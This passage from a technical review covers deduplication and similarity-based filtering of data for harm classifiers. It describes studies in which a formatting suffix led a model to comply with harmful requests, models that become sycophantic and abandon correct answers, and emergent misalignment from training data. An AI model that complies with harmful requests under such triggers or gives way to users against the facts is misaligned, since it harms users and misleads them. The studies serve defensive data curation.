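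Comparing every text with every other takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons for $n$ texts. MinHash avoids most of them. Lee and colleagues applied it to sequences of five tokens:

1. A hash function assigns each sequence a number that is effectively random, and each text keeps its smallest. Two texts have the same smallest number with a probability equal to their Jaccard index.
2. Repeating this gives each text a signature of 9,000 numbers, divided into 450 bands of 20.
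3. Two texts become candidates if they agree on all 20 numbers in at least one band. For a Jaccard index of $s$, the probability is $1-(1-s^{20})^{450}$.
4. The method confirms a candidate pair if its edit similarity is above 0.8. This is one minus the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text.
5. It links the confirmed pairs into groups of duplicates.

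The formula makes the cutoff fairly sharp. A pair with a Jaccard index of 0.8 becomes a candidate 99.5% of the time, compared with 30% at 0.7 and under 2% at 0.6. Suppose a limescale answer is 200 words long and its harmful version adds one 12-word sentence about bleach. If each word counts as one token, the two answers share 192 of 212 five-word sequences, so their Jaccard index is 0.91, and their edit similarity is 0.94. MinHash would almost certainly group them as duplicates.

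### Matching the meaning

Embeddings can catch the rewordings that word overlap misses. The best-known method comes from Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*:

1. An encoder turns each item into an embedding.
2. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into $k$ clusters of nearby points.
3. Within each cluster, the method computes the cosine similarity of every pair and treats pairs above a threshold as duplicates.
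4. From each group of duplicates, it keeps the item least similar to the cluster's centre and deletes the rest.

If the clusters are equal in size, comparing rollouts only within clusters divides the number of comparisons by about $k$. The 320,000 rollouts that Gupta and colleagues generated per model would take about 51 billion comparisons without clustering and about 100 million with 500 clusters. However, this method misses duplicates that fall in different clusters. Grouping the rollouts by prompt instead would take only 10 million comparisons, but would miss a stock refusal that recurs under thousands of prompts.

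| Method | Work for $n$ texts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Proportional to $n$ | Any change of wording |
| Shared passages | Proportional to total length | Short texts, rewording |
| MinHash | Roughly proportional to $n$, plus checking candidates | Paraphrases with few words in common |
| SemDeDup | Encoding every text, plus about $n^2/k$ comparisons | Duplicates in different clusters, and any below the threshold |

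Abbas and colleagues used SemDeDup to delete 37% of 440 million captioned images without lowering the accuracy of the model they trained on the rest. The gains on C4 were smaller, a 10% to 15% reduction in computation. They set the similarity threshold by hand to reach the dataset size they wanted, so it doesn't mark the point where two items stop meaning the same thing. Which member of each group of near-duplicates they kept made almost no difference, but that won't hold for labelled pairs, where one member may be harmful and the other safe.

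Later tools keep the method but change its settings. Abbas and colleagues took their text embeddings from a small general-purpose language model, whereas NVIDIA now recommends encoders trained to compare sentences. NVIDIA's example removes duplicates only above 0.99 similarity, a cutoff that doesn't transfer directly to other encoders. *CuraWeb* (2026), on cleaning web text, argues that a fixed cutoff such as 0.95 deletes too much near the boundary, and uses a weighted vote for pairs between 0.90 and 1.00. The vote keeps useful documents, but it doesn't use labels either.

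### Duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench

Two of the most widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and the standard version of HarmBench (200 prompts), contain many near-duplicates. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared all pairs of prompts within each set using the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its cosine similarity to at least one other prompt reached a threshold. For comparison, they took samples of the same sizes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

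| Dataset | Threshold | Duplicated | GSM8K sample of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.85 | About 89% | About 6% |
| AdvBench | 0.95 | Over 45% | Not stated |
| AdvBench | 0.99 | Over 11% | Not stated |
| HarmBench | 0.85 | 16% | 3.5% |

The comparison with GSM8K probably overstates the problem. AdvBench consists of short commands with similar openings, which can have high similarity scores even when their aims differ, as can different answers to the same prompt. A better baseline would be short commands that people had checked for different aims. However, the figure for the 0.99 threshold doesn't depend much on the baseline, and even at that threshold more than one prompt in ten is a near copy.

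For their own experiments, Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of duplicates at the 0.9 threshold, which cut AdvBench from 520 prompts to 207. If a guard catches 90% of AdvBench, the standard error of that figure is 1.3 percentage points with 520 independent prompts and 2.1 with 207. Golchin and Wetter's HarmBench figures are inconsistent. They report that about 85% of its 200 prompts are unique at 0.9, so about 30 have a duplicate. Keeping one per group should have removed at least 15 prompts, but they kept all 200.

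Any team that samples responses to these prompts will inherit the repetition.

### One paraphrase and one safe twin

Suppose a team deletes near-duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.90. Response A is a limescale answer that recommends bleach. Response B gives the same advice in other words and has a similarity of 0.95 to A. Response C is a safe version of A that leaves out the bleach, and it has a similarity of 0.93 to A. If the filter keeps A, it deletes both B and C. Losing B doesn't matter, but C was the example from which the classifier would have learned the boundary between harmful and safe answers. SemDeDup's own rule could be worse, since it might keep only C and leave no harmful answer.

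A threshold of 0.94 would keep C here, but only because of the numbers chosen. A twin that differs by one sentence is often closer to the original than a paraphrase is. In that case, any threshold that removes the paraphrase also removes the twin.

The simplest remedy is to compare only responses with the same label. The filter then removes B as a duplicate of A, since both are labeled harmful, and keeps C because it is labeled safe. This method needs no record of how the team generated the data, but it relies on the labels. If the judge had wrongly labeled B safe, the filter would not remove it as a duplicate of A. If B were also close enough to C, the filter might delete C as a duplicate of B, leaving a mislabeled harmful response in place of the safe one.

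A team can instead compare whole pairs. The filter then deletes (B, D) as a duplicate of (A, C) only if B repeats A and D repeats C. If D is safe in a quite different way from C, both pairs stay. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a data-preparation tool, does this for exact copies. It fingerprints the preferred and rejected responses together, so two pairs that share only one response are not duplicates. The drawback is that repeats can build up in one half of the data, since A and B both stay whenever C and D differ.

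Pairs are also hard to define when the responses come from repeated sampling. For example, 5 harmful and 45 safe rollouts of one prompt have no natural pairing. In this case, the team does better to keep at most a fixed number of responses from each cluster, which limits any one case's influence without requiring a decision about which responses are duplicates.

The cap has to apply to each label separately. Suppose all 50 rollouts fall into one cluster and five of them are harmful. If the team keeps 10 at random, there is a 31% chance that none of the harmful ones are included. Keeping up to five of each label retains all five harmful rollouts, but it also raises the harmful share from 10% to 50%, so the team must set the classifier's threshold on data with a realistic share of harm. The five rollouts kept for a label can also be identical unless the team removes exact copies first.

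When twins are generated together and the link between them is recorded, the safest choice is to keep or remove each pair as a unit. For repeated sampling, it is more practical to remove near-duplicates within each label and then apply a cap. These recommendations are based on arithmetic. A direct test would train the same classifier on each version of the data and compare its errors on new pairs.

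### Contrast or label error?

Keeping close neighbours with opposite labels also keeps labelling mistakes. If answer A is harmful and the judge wrongly marks its near-duplicate B as safe, the two look like a contrastive pair.

Labelling errors can often give paraphrases opposite labels. At the error rates Zhu and colleagues estimated for BeaverTails, this would happen to about 20% of unsafe paraphrase pairs and 26% of safe ones, if errors on the two paraphrases were independent. With data that noisy, a team can't assume that a neighbour with the opposite label is a useful contrast.

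Exact copies are the easiest duplicates to handle, because two different labels can't both be right when the prompt, response and policy are all the same. The fingerprint used to find them has to cover everything the classifier reads, including the prompt and, for a classifier like Shieldstral's, the accompanying question.

When near copies have different labels, a reviewer can look at only the words that differ and ask whether the policy depends on them. If one response says "an hour" and the other says "sixty minutes", one label is wrong, because that difference can't make a safe response harmful. An extra instruction to "add bleach" can, so both labels may be correct. As in any recheck, the reviewer shouldn't see the existing labels before deciding.

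How the two responses were produced helps the team decide which pairs to check first. If a generator wrote them as a harmful response and its harmless twin, the opposite labels were intended, and the reviewer mainly needs to confirm that the generator followed instructions. If they are two rollouts that a judge labelled separately, a labelling error is more likely. After correcting labels, the team should run the filter again, because B, once marked harmful, is an ordinary duplicate of A.

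### Keeping relatives on one side of the split

Removing duplicates doesn't prevent leakage on its own, because the twins that a team deliberately keeps are still closely related. If the team assigns 90% of records to training at random, a test record's twin will be in the training set 90% of the time. Splitting by source prompt, as Jeon and colleagues did, keeps all rollouts of a prompt together but can still separate the prompt from its benign twin or its translations.

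*HaloGuard 1.0* avoids this by assigning each component to a single split. A component contains a base prompt, its benign twin, every disguised or reformatted version, and all the translations. The split is chosen using a hash, so the same data and settings always produce the same division. String comparison can't replace this grouping, because a prompt and its Swahili translation have few words in common.

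*HaloGuard 1.0* warns that separating twins would make the test measure familiarity with a topic instead of judgement about intent. This could make the score too high or too low, because a classifier that has memorised "limescale answers are harmful" will be right about a paraphrase of its training example and wrong about the safe twin. Neither result shows how it would do on an unfamiliar topic.

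A team can build the components from its records of which prompt and pair each response came from, then merge any two components that contain near-duplicates of each other. Merging can group responses that have little in common, because A may resemble B and B may resemble E even when A and E are not alike. Lee and colleagues found that most groups of near-duplicates in C4 had two members, but one had 250,933. With a group that large, a team can put all of it in the training set or raise the similarity threshold for merging.

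Public benchmarks need a separate check because their splits are already fixed. When Lee and colleagues found the same text in both training and test data, they deleted the training copy. This leaves the benchmark unchanged, so its scores stay comparable with other people's results.

### Does thinning the data strengthen shortcuts?

Choosing a subset by embeddings could in principle make a shortcut stronger, by deleting the unusual examples that contradict it. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested this on ten datasets with known shortcuts, two of them text. They measured how strongly a surface feature $a$ goes with a label $y$ by

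$$B(y,a) = \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

and took the largest value in the dataset as its bias level. A value of 1 means no association. Among WildGuardMix's responses to harmful prompts, every harmful one is a compliance, while about half of all the responses are compliances, so the bias level is 2.0.

Selecting examples by their embeddings hardly changed the bias level. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually indicates the type of bird, random subsets containing 10% of the data had a bias level of 1.87. Subsets chosen by distance from the nearest cluster centre had levels between 1.89 and 2.00. Selecting by scores based on how a model learns each example changed the bias much more. On another image dataset, random selection gave a level of 1.92, while choosing the examples that were hard for a model gave 1.54 and choosing the easy ones gave 2.0.

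A lower bias level didn't reliably produce a better classifier. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, Dharmasiri and colleagues measured accuracy on the combination of label and feature that the classifier handled worst. Training on a random 40% of the data gave 77.4%. Subsets chosen by embeddings gave between 70.3% and 79.3%, depending on which distances they kept. A subset balanced as far as possible across the combinations gave only 72.0%.

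These results support embedding-based selection in general, but they give less support for using it to remove near-duplicates from contrastive pairs. In generated pairs, unlike in Waterbirds, the examples that contradict the shortcut are often near copies of the ones that support it, so a filter that ignores labels deletes the contradicting examples first.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 harmful compliances, 800 safe refusals and 200 safe compliances, and each safe compliance is a near-duplicate of a harmful one. The rule "compliance means harmful" gets 90% of the labels right. If a filter deletes the 200 safe compliances as duplicates, the rule gets every label right, and the classifier can fit the data without learning anything else. If the filter compares only examples with the same label, it keeps those 200. If it also cuts the 800 refusals to 100 because most are stock phrases, the rule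 is right on 1,100 of 1,300 examples, or about 85%.

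## How is similarity used to select harmful responses, and how well does it work?

A team can use similarity to find both duplicates and harmful responses. To find harmful responses, it can rank several hundred thousand unread rollouts by how closely they resemble a few dozen known harmful ones, then send only the top of the ranking to a judge or an annotator. The share of harmful responses that reach the top depends on the scoring formula and on where the vectors come from.

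### Scoring against known examples

The simplest score is a response's highest cosine similarity to any item in the seed set. For a response with vector $x$ and seeds $h_1, \dots, h_n$, this nearest-seed score is

$$s_{\text{near}}(x) = \max_i \cos(x, h_i)$$

The difference score instead compares the response with two averages, the mean vector of the harmful examples, $\bar h$, and the mean vector of the safe ones, $\bar g$:

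$$s_{\text{diff}}(x) = \cos(x, \bar h) - \cos(x, \bar g)$$

Suppose vectors have only two components and there are two seeds, the limescale answer with bleach at (0.96, 0.28) and a fraudulent email at (0, 1). Their mean is (0.48, 0.64), which has length 0.8. The safe examples have a mean of (0.9, 0). The two new responses are a safe descaler answer at (1, 0) and a fake invoice from a cleaning company at (0.6, 0.8).

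The safe answer has a similarity of 0.96 to the bleach seed and 0 to the email, so its nearest-seed score is 0.96. Its similarity to the harmful mean is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and its similarity to the safe mean is 1, so its difference score is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

| Response | Harmful? | Nearest-seed score | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent email (seed) | Yes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Limescale answer with bleach (seed) | Yes | 1.00 | −0.16 |
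| Fake invoice | Yes | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Safe descaler answer | No | 0.96 | −0.40 |

The nearest-seed score ranks the safe answer above the fake invoice because the safe answer is almost a copy of the bleach seed. The difference score ranks those two correctly, but it gives a negative value to the bleach answer, which the team already knows is harmful. This is because averaging the bleach answer with an unrelated email moved the harmful mean away from the bleach answer. A cutoff of −0.3 on the difference score would classify all four responses correctly, but the team could find that cutoff only by testing on labelled responses.

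### Finding a direction without labels

Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, tried to remove harmful examples from a dataset without using seeds, before training a model on it. They assumed that harmful examples lie farther from the dataset's centre than safe ones.

1. They took an activation vector for each example from the model itself and subtracted the average of all the vectors, giving $z_i$.
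2. They found the direction along which these centred vectors spread out most, known as the leading singular vector:

$$v_1 = \underset{\lVert v \rVert = 1}{\arg\max} \sum_i (z_i \cdot v)^2$$

3. They scored each example by $s_i = (z_i \cdot v_1)^2$ and removed those above a threshold.

A version with $k$ directions scores each example by averaging its squared projections on the first $k$ singular vectors. The method uses labels only at the end, when it chooses the threshold and $k$ with 100 labelled examples. The widest spread in a dataset need not relate to harm and could equally reflect topic or length. Squaring also discards the sign, so examples far out at either end of a direction get high scores.

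The test data were 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, 900 of them harmful. With one direction, the filter's area under the ROC curve was 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. It removed 530 harmful examples and 452 safe ones, a precision of 54% and a recall of 59%, and missed the other 370 harmful examples. Adding directions made the filter less selective. With 16 directions, recall rose to 79%, but precision fell to 35%, barely better than the 30% expected from random selection.

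In the earlier example of 10,000 rollouts, 360 of them harmful, a filter with the one-direction version's error rates would flag 212 harmful responses and about 2,075 safe ones. A reviewer would have to read nearly eleven flagged responses to find each harmful one, compared with about 28 responses if they read at random.

Filtering made the retrained models safer. When Choi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on data that was 25% harmful, an automatic classifier flagged 39.9% of its answers to test questions as harmful. Filtering the data before training lowered this to 28.8%, while deleting the same number of examples at random lowered it only to 37.9%. When 30% of the data was harmful, filtering did slightly better than deleting every example labelled harmful (29.6% against 32.0%). Choi and colleagues suggest that some examples labelled safe also damage a model's safety, and that their filter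 removes some of these.

Another possible explanation is the position at which the activation vectors were read. Each vector came from the start of the response, because this separated the classes better than reading it at the end. A language model processes text from left to right, so at that point it has processed only the prompt and at most the first token of the response. The filter therefore mostly scored the prompts, and it may have removed dangerous prompts along with the safe responses to them. It would be nearly useless on contrastive pairs, because both responses to one prompt would get almost the same score.

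### Training a small classifier on the vectors

The difference score is already a simple classifier. In the two-component example, for vectors of length 1, it equals −0.4 times the first component plus 0.8 times the second. Those weights come from the two averages. A team with enough labelled examples can instead learn the weights $w$ and an offset $b$ from the data, and estimate the probability of harm as

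$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used text embeddings this way to filter web pages for a language model's initial training. GPT-4o-mini rated sample pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). The team added a classification layer to each of five embedding models and trained both together to predict the rating. A long page received the rating of its most unsafe chunk. For the larger embedding models, mistakes on unsafe pages counted 100 times as much as mistakes on safe ones.

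| Classifier | F1 averaged over the six ratings | Recall, pages rated 1 or more | Recall, pages rated 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-base (137 million parameters) | 0.41 | 77% | 68% |
| gte-large (434 million) | 0.45 | 89% | 66% |
| multilingual-e5-large (560 million) | 0.39 | 92% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, prompted | 0.35 | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of gte-base and Qwen | 0.36 | 95% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3, as released | Not stated | 10% | 26% |

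The embedding classifiers matched or beat a prompted language model many times their size, but gte-large still rated about a third of the seriously unsafe pages below 3. A filter that removed everything rated 1 or more would catch many of those. Taking the higher of two ratings improved recall but flagged more safe pages, a trade-off that suited a team that cared most about keeping unsafe text out. GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings treated as correct, so these figures measure agreement with another model. Llama Guard scored low partly because its policy differs from this rating scale, on which a single "damn" is enough for a 1.

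These results also come from web pages and from embedding models that the team retrained for the task, so they provide little evidence about how well plain cosine similarity in an off-the-shelf embedding ranks chat responses.

In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) used activations instead and classified only prompts. Their classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers that takes as input the prompt's average activation vector at layer 57 of Llama 3.3 70B. They chose the layer where the average cosine similarity between sentences and their translations most exceeded the average for unrelated sentences. Such a layer should represent meaning more than language, so a classifier trained on it should also work in languages it hasn't seen.

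Accuracy depended heavily on the layer used, averaging 73% at layer 57, 64% at layer 10 and 59% at the last layer across four toxicity datasets. On six multilingual benchmarks, the classifier reached 86.4%, compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard, a guard model trained on 1.9 million examples. But some of these benchmarks contain mostly or only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them doesn't measure false alarms. On two translated datasets that mix harmful and harmless text, PolyGuard scored slightly higher (78.3% to 76.7%, and 76.5% to 75.1%).

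OMNIGUARD's speed advantage is much clearer. It reuses the main model's activations and took 0.04 seconds on a test where the fastest separate guard took 4.85 seconds. Its small network is also easy to update. On harmful requests disguised as computer code, accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 100% after fewer than five new examples.

### Tracing a behaviour with a model's own outputs

The most detailed test of similarity ranking is Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri. They looked for the training examples that caused a model to comply with harmful requests, and built their reference vector from that model's own responses.

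The model was OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate checkpoints. It went through a stage called direct preference optimisation (DPO) late in its training. Each item in this stage is a prompt with an accepted and a rejected response, and training makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri noticed that the model became less safe during this stage. Before DPO, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the original request but complied 95% of the time when the user added "(no more than 50 words)".

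They built the reference vector in four steps.

1. **Prompts.** Another model, Grok 4, wrote 8,000 harmful requests in 20 categories. The researchers paired these with formatting instructions drawn from a list of 12.
2. **Rollouts.** The checkpoints from before and after DPO each answered every request 100 times with the formatting instruction and 100 times without it. GPT-5-mini scored the responses for toxicity.
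3. **Selection.** The researchers kept a request only if the later checkpoint gave harmful answers when the instruction was present, and every other combination scored zero. Only 150 of the 8,000 requests passed.
4. **Subtraction.** For each of the 150, they fed both checkpoints' responses through the earlier checkpoint and averaged the activations over each response's tokens. They subtracted the refusal's vector from the compliance's vector, then averaged the 150 differences.

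In symbols, with $a(p, r)$ for the averaged activation vector of response $r$ to prompt $p$, the reference vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\left[a(p_i, r_i^{\text{after}}) - a(p_i, r_i^{\text{before}})\right]$$

Each of the 378,000 preference pairs gets a vector in the same way, $d = a(p, r^{\text{accepted}}) - a(p, r^{\text{rejected}})$, and the pair's score is $\cos(v, d)$. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so subtraction removes much of what they share, including the topic. This is a considerable advantage over the scores above, where a shared topic can outweigh the relevant difference.

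To check that the vector represented the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the earlier checkpoint's activations at layer 20 while the model answered. The model began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but it almost never complied with those that didn't.

Most of the top-ranked pairs, with similarities of up to 0.59, were responses to requests for explicit or insulting material, where the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. The bottom-ranked pairs, down to −0.63, had the opposite pattern. But the ranking followed compliance more closely than harm. In one of the five lowest pairs, at −0.57, the accepted response was a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. A team using such a ranking to collect harmful responses would find many that comply with edgy requests, but would still have to label each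 one for harm.

### What the ranking achieved

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the dataset, repeated the DPO stage from the earlier checkpoint, and measured how often the new model gave harmful answers to 120 real user prompts of the same form.

| Change to the dataset | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
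| Swap accepted and rejected in those pairs | 78% | The same, plus a small loss in mathematics |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant loss in mathematics |

The 30,000 pairs make up 8% of the dataset, so the ranking traced much of the harmful behaviour to a small part of the data. The remaining 37% of the harmful behaviour came from elsewhere, perhaps from lower-ranked pairs. Swapping the labels worked better than removing the pairs because swapped pairs train the model to refuse.

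For comparison, the researchers ranked the pairs with a judge, GPT-5-mini, and with a gradient method, which estimates how far training on each pair would push the model towards the behaviour. Similarity did best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but the judge and the gradient method both did better than similarity at the smallest removal size. This suggests that the first few thousand pairs in the similarity ranking were less relevant than those in the judge's ranking, which matters to anyone who can review only the top of a ranking.

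Ranking the whole dataset by similarity cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the vector. The second step produced about 3.2 million rollouts for GPT-5-mini to score. At the price per response implied by the judge's $500, scoring them would have cost roughly $2,100, though short refusals would be cheaper. Similarity is therefore the cheapest option only for a team that reuses its vector or has already sampled and judged its model's outputs for another reason, as teams building a harm classifier from own-output data usually have.

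The 84% shows that knowing which model wrote each response is useful, but comparing it with the 63% isn't fair. To choose the four models, Xiao and Aranguri counted how many of each model's accepted responses appeared among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, so the choice relied on a ranking. They tried four rankings, each of which picked a different set of models, and the 84% comes from the best set. The ranking that picked this set compared each pair with all 150 difference vectors separately and took the highest similarity, which is the nearest-seed score applied to differences. Removing four models also deletes more data. If all 20 had contributed equally, 37% of the pairs would involve at least one of the four, so removing them would delete about 139,000 pairs instead of 30,000.

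Even with those reservations, recording each response's author takes almost no effort and gives a team a second way to find a problem they have only partly located using similarity.

### When there is no small set to find

The same method failed on a different behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applied it to OLMo 3 7B, which became much more likely during DPO to abandon a correct answer when the user objected. Removing up to 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs didn't reduce the behaviour.

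The data contained no obvious examples of the behaviour to remove. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the assistant was right to accept the correction. The behaviour depended on which models had written the responses. In half of the dataset, a large model that gives way easily wrote every accepted response, and a small one that rarely does wrote every rejected response. A model trained on that half gave way 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels before training, the rate was 0.6%. Each pair reflected the difference between the two models, but too slightly for any one pair to stand out.

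Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), tested several ranking methods on both kinds of problem. They first mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, so they knew which examples were harmful. Training on this mixture makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

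| Method | Share of the harmful examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Activation similarity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Gradient method (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Trained probe on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge (Gemini 3 Flash) | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Activation similarity removed 6,000 examples, of which 4,058 were harmful. Half the examples in the dataset were harmful, so random selection would have removed about 3,000 harmful ones, which makes this a modest improvement on chance. The trained probe was only somewhat better, while the LLM judge found nearly all the harmful examples. This is a large improvement since 2024, when Choi and colleagues found that asking Llama 2 to pick out harmful examples worked worse than choosing at random.

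The table also shows that a method's effect on the retrained model is a poor measure of how many harmful examples it found. The gradient method found more of them than activation similarity did, yet left twice as much misbehaviour in the retrained model. Gradient methods also vary, and *Bergson* (2026) describes one that reduced emergent misalignment at least as much as filtering with the WildGuard classifier did. Anyone selecting training data for a harm classifier needs to know what share of the harmful examples a method finds, which most of these studies don't report.

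Rosser and Lee then studied seven habits that OLMo 3 7B shows after ordinary training, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-ranked 10% of the data generally worked no better than removing 10% at random. Refusal was the clear exception. It was also the only habit that didn't increase when they trained the model only on programming or reasoning problems, which suggests that the model learns it from particular examples.

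That exception is encouraging for work on harm classifiers. Xiao and Aranguri traced a change in what the model refuses, and their top-ranked pairs showed that change openly. The harm in a harmful response is usually visible in the text too, like the bleach in the limescale answer, so harmful responses should resemble those pairs more than the faint traces of sycophancy.

### Text embeddings and activations

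Most of the evidence above comes from activations, but many similarity filters use text embeddings, and results for one may not hold for the other. An embedding represents a text's meaning, so two answers about limescale have similar embeddings even if only one mentions bleach. A language model uses its activations to predict its next words, so they also carry information about what the model is doing, including whether it is refusing.

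Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) makes the related argument that an embedding bundles every aspect of a text into one vector. Its method instead breaks the model's activations down into separate concepts and predicts which of them training will strengthen. In OLMo 3's preference data, the method found groups of pairs that rewarded the model for accepting harmful requests presented as fiction. Correcting for them removed the loss of safety while keeping most of the gain in general performance. The same approach only partly stopped the model from inventing web links. Goodfire sells a product based on the method, and its account doesn't directly compare the method with embeddings on the same task.

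Activations are available only to those who can run the model's weights, and a vector built for one model generally can't be used on another. Using activations also requires more choices, such as which layer to use and which tokens to average over, and Verma and colleagues' results show how much a bad choice of layer can hurt performance. An embedding model, by contrast, can score text from any source, including a model available only as a hosted service.

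Subtracting the average embedding may narrow the gap between them. A team with 50 rollouts of the limescale question could average their embeddings and subtract that average from each one, which would remove much of what the answers share and leave more of what distinguishes them. Xiao and Aranguri's method does something similar with pairs of activation vectors, but whether it would work as well with text embeddings is untested. If the added sentence about bleach barely changes an answer's embedding, there would be little to find after the subtraction.

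## Which unsafe responses does similarity filtering miss, and why?

A similarity filter gives every response a score and keeps those above a threshold. It separates harmful responses from safe ones only if the lowest-scoring harmful response still scores above the highest-scoring safe one:

$$\min_{x \in H} s(x) > \max_{x \in S} s(x)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful responses, $S$ is the set of safe ones, and $s$ is the nearest-seed score or any other score. If a safe response scores as high as a harmful one, no threshold can flag the harmful response without also flagging the safe one. In the earlier two-component example, the safe descaler answer scored 0.96 and the fake invoice scored 0.80, so any threshold that flags the invoice also flags the descaler answer.

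A large dataset will almost always break this condition somewhere, and the area under the ROC curve measures how often. Choi and colleagues' filter scored 0.69, so it put about 31% of harmful-safe pairs in the wrong order. It also matters which responses the filter misses, because some kinds of harmful response consistently score low. Sampling more of these only produces more misses, whereas a team could make up for random errors by sampling more responses.

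### When the topic outweighs the intent

An embedding reflects a text's topic more than its purpose. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung et al., 2024) measured this with 250 matched pairs of prompts, one safe and one unsafe, divided equally among ten types. Most of the prompts came from XSTest, and the researchers wrote 50 unsafe ones to complete the set. They embedded every prompt with 11 encoders, ranging from small open models to a hosted one from OpenAI.

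Encoders differ in how similar they make unrelated texts, so Kim and colleagues rescaled each cosine:

$$\cos_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\cos - \mu}{1 - \mu}$$

The constant $\mu$ is the average cosine similarity an encoder gives to randomly paired prompts from BeaverTails. After rescaling, unrelated prompts average 0 and identical ones score 1. The table gives the average over all 11 encoders.

| Type of pair | What separates the safe prompt from the unsafe one | Normalised similarity |
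|---|---|---|
| History | Asking for facts, or for a biased account | 0.637 |
| Context | A game or sport, or real life | 0.592 |
| Discrimination (group) | A nonsensical group, or a real one | 0.531 |
| Definitions | Defining a harmful act, or doing it | 0.520 |
| Privacy (fictional) | A fictional character, or a private person | 0.503 |
| Target | A fish, for example, or a human | 0.486 |
| Homonyms | "Killing" a program, or a person | 0.419 |
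| Privacy (public) | A public building, or a private home | 0.386 |
| Discrimination (action) | An absurd claim, or a hostile one | 0.371 |
| Figurative language | "Killing" time, or people | 0.359 |

The encoders did best on pairs where the changed word also changed the subject, as when "time" replaces "people", and worst on pairs where only the purpose changed. For example, most could hardly distinguish a question about why Hitler attacked Poland from one about why he was right to do so. The pairs also vary in length and word overlap, which may explain some of the differences in results between types of pair.

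Even 0.359 is high for a filter, because unrelated prompts average 0. If the only seed is a request for help stealing a car, the same request about a video game might score 0.6, while a request for help with tax fraud might score 0.1. The filter would rank the harmless request above the harmful one. Adding a seed about tax fraud would fix that error, but it would also raise the scores of innocent questions about tax.

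Kim and colleagues used only short English prompts. Contrastive responses are probably harder to tell apart, since two long answers about limescale can be identical except for one sentence. Using a language model's internals instead of text embeddings doesn't remove the problem. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the model's gradients to estimate how much training on one prompt would change its reaction to another. By this measure, harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes were highly similar before safety training and remained so throughout.

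### A threshold fits only one encoder

Kim and colleagues' random pairs also show that cosine scores depend on the encoder, so a team can't copy a threshold from someone else's filter. Random pairs had an average cosine of 0.092 (standard deviation 0.109) with one widely used encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, and 0.721 (standard deviation 0.043) with another, sentence-t5-base.

A cutoff of 0.8 would therefore work differently for the two encoders. Converted back to ordinary cosines, the average history pair scores about 0.73 with the first encoder and 0.91 with the second, so the cutoff would flag it only with the second. For the first encoder, 0.8 is 6.5 standard deviations above the average for unrelated prompts, so hardly any unrelated pairs would reach it. For the second, it is only 1.8 above, and about 3% of unrelated pairs would reach it if the scores followed a normal distribution.

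That 3% grows quickly with the number of seeds, because a nearest-seed filter flags a response that matches any of them. If matches were independent, about 74% of unrelated texts would match at least one of 40 seeds. Real matches aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a team still has to reset its threshold when it adds many seeds.

Rescaling the cosines makes encoders easier to compare, but it doesn't make a threshold chosen for one encoder valid for another. After rescaling, context pairs still averaged 0.43 with one encoder and 0.65 with another. The threshold has to come from labelled responses like those the team will filter, scored with the encoder the team will use.

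### Negated and implied advice

"Never add bleach to the descaler" is good advice, but removing "never" turns it into an instruction that could poison someone. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested whether encoders capture this kind of difference. Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, used a tool to negate the first sentence in each pair, and checked whether the encoders placed the original closer to its negation or to the second sentence.

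| Human rating of the second sentence (0 to 1) | How often the negation was closer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (a different topic, or little in common) | 99.27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly equivalent) | 51.57% |
| 0.8 to 1 (nearly a paraphrase) | About 23% |

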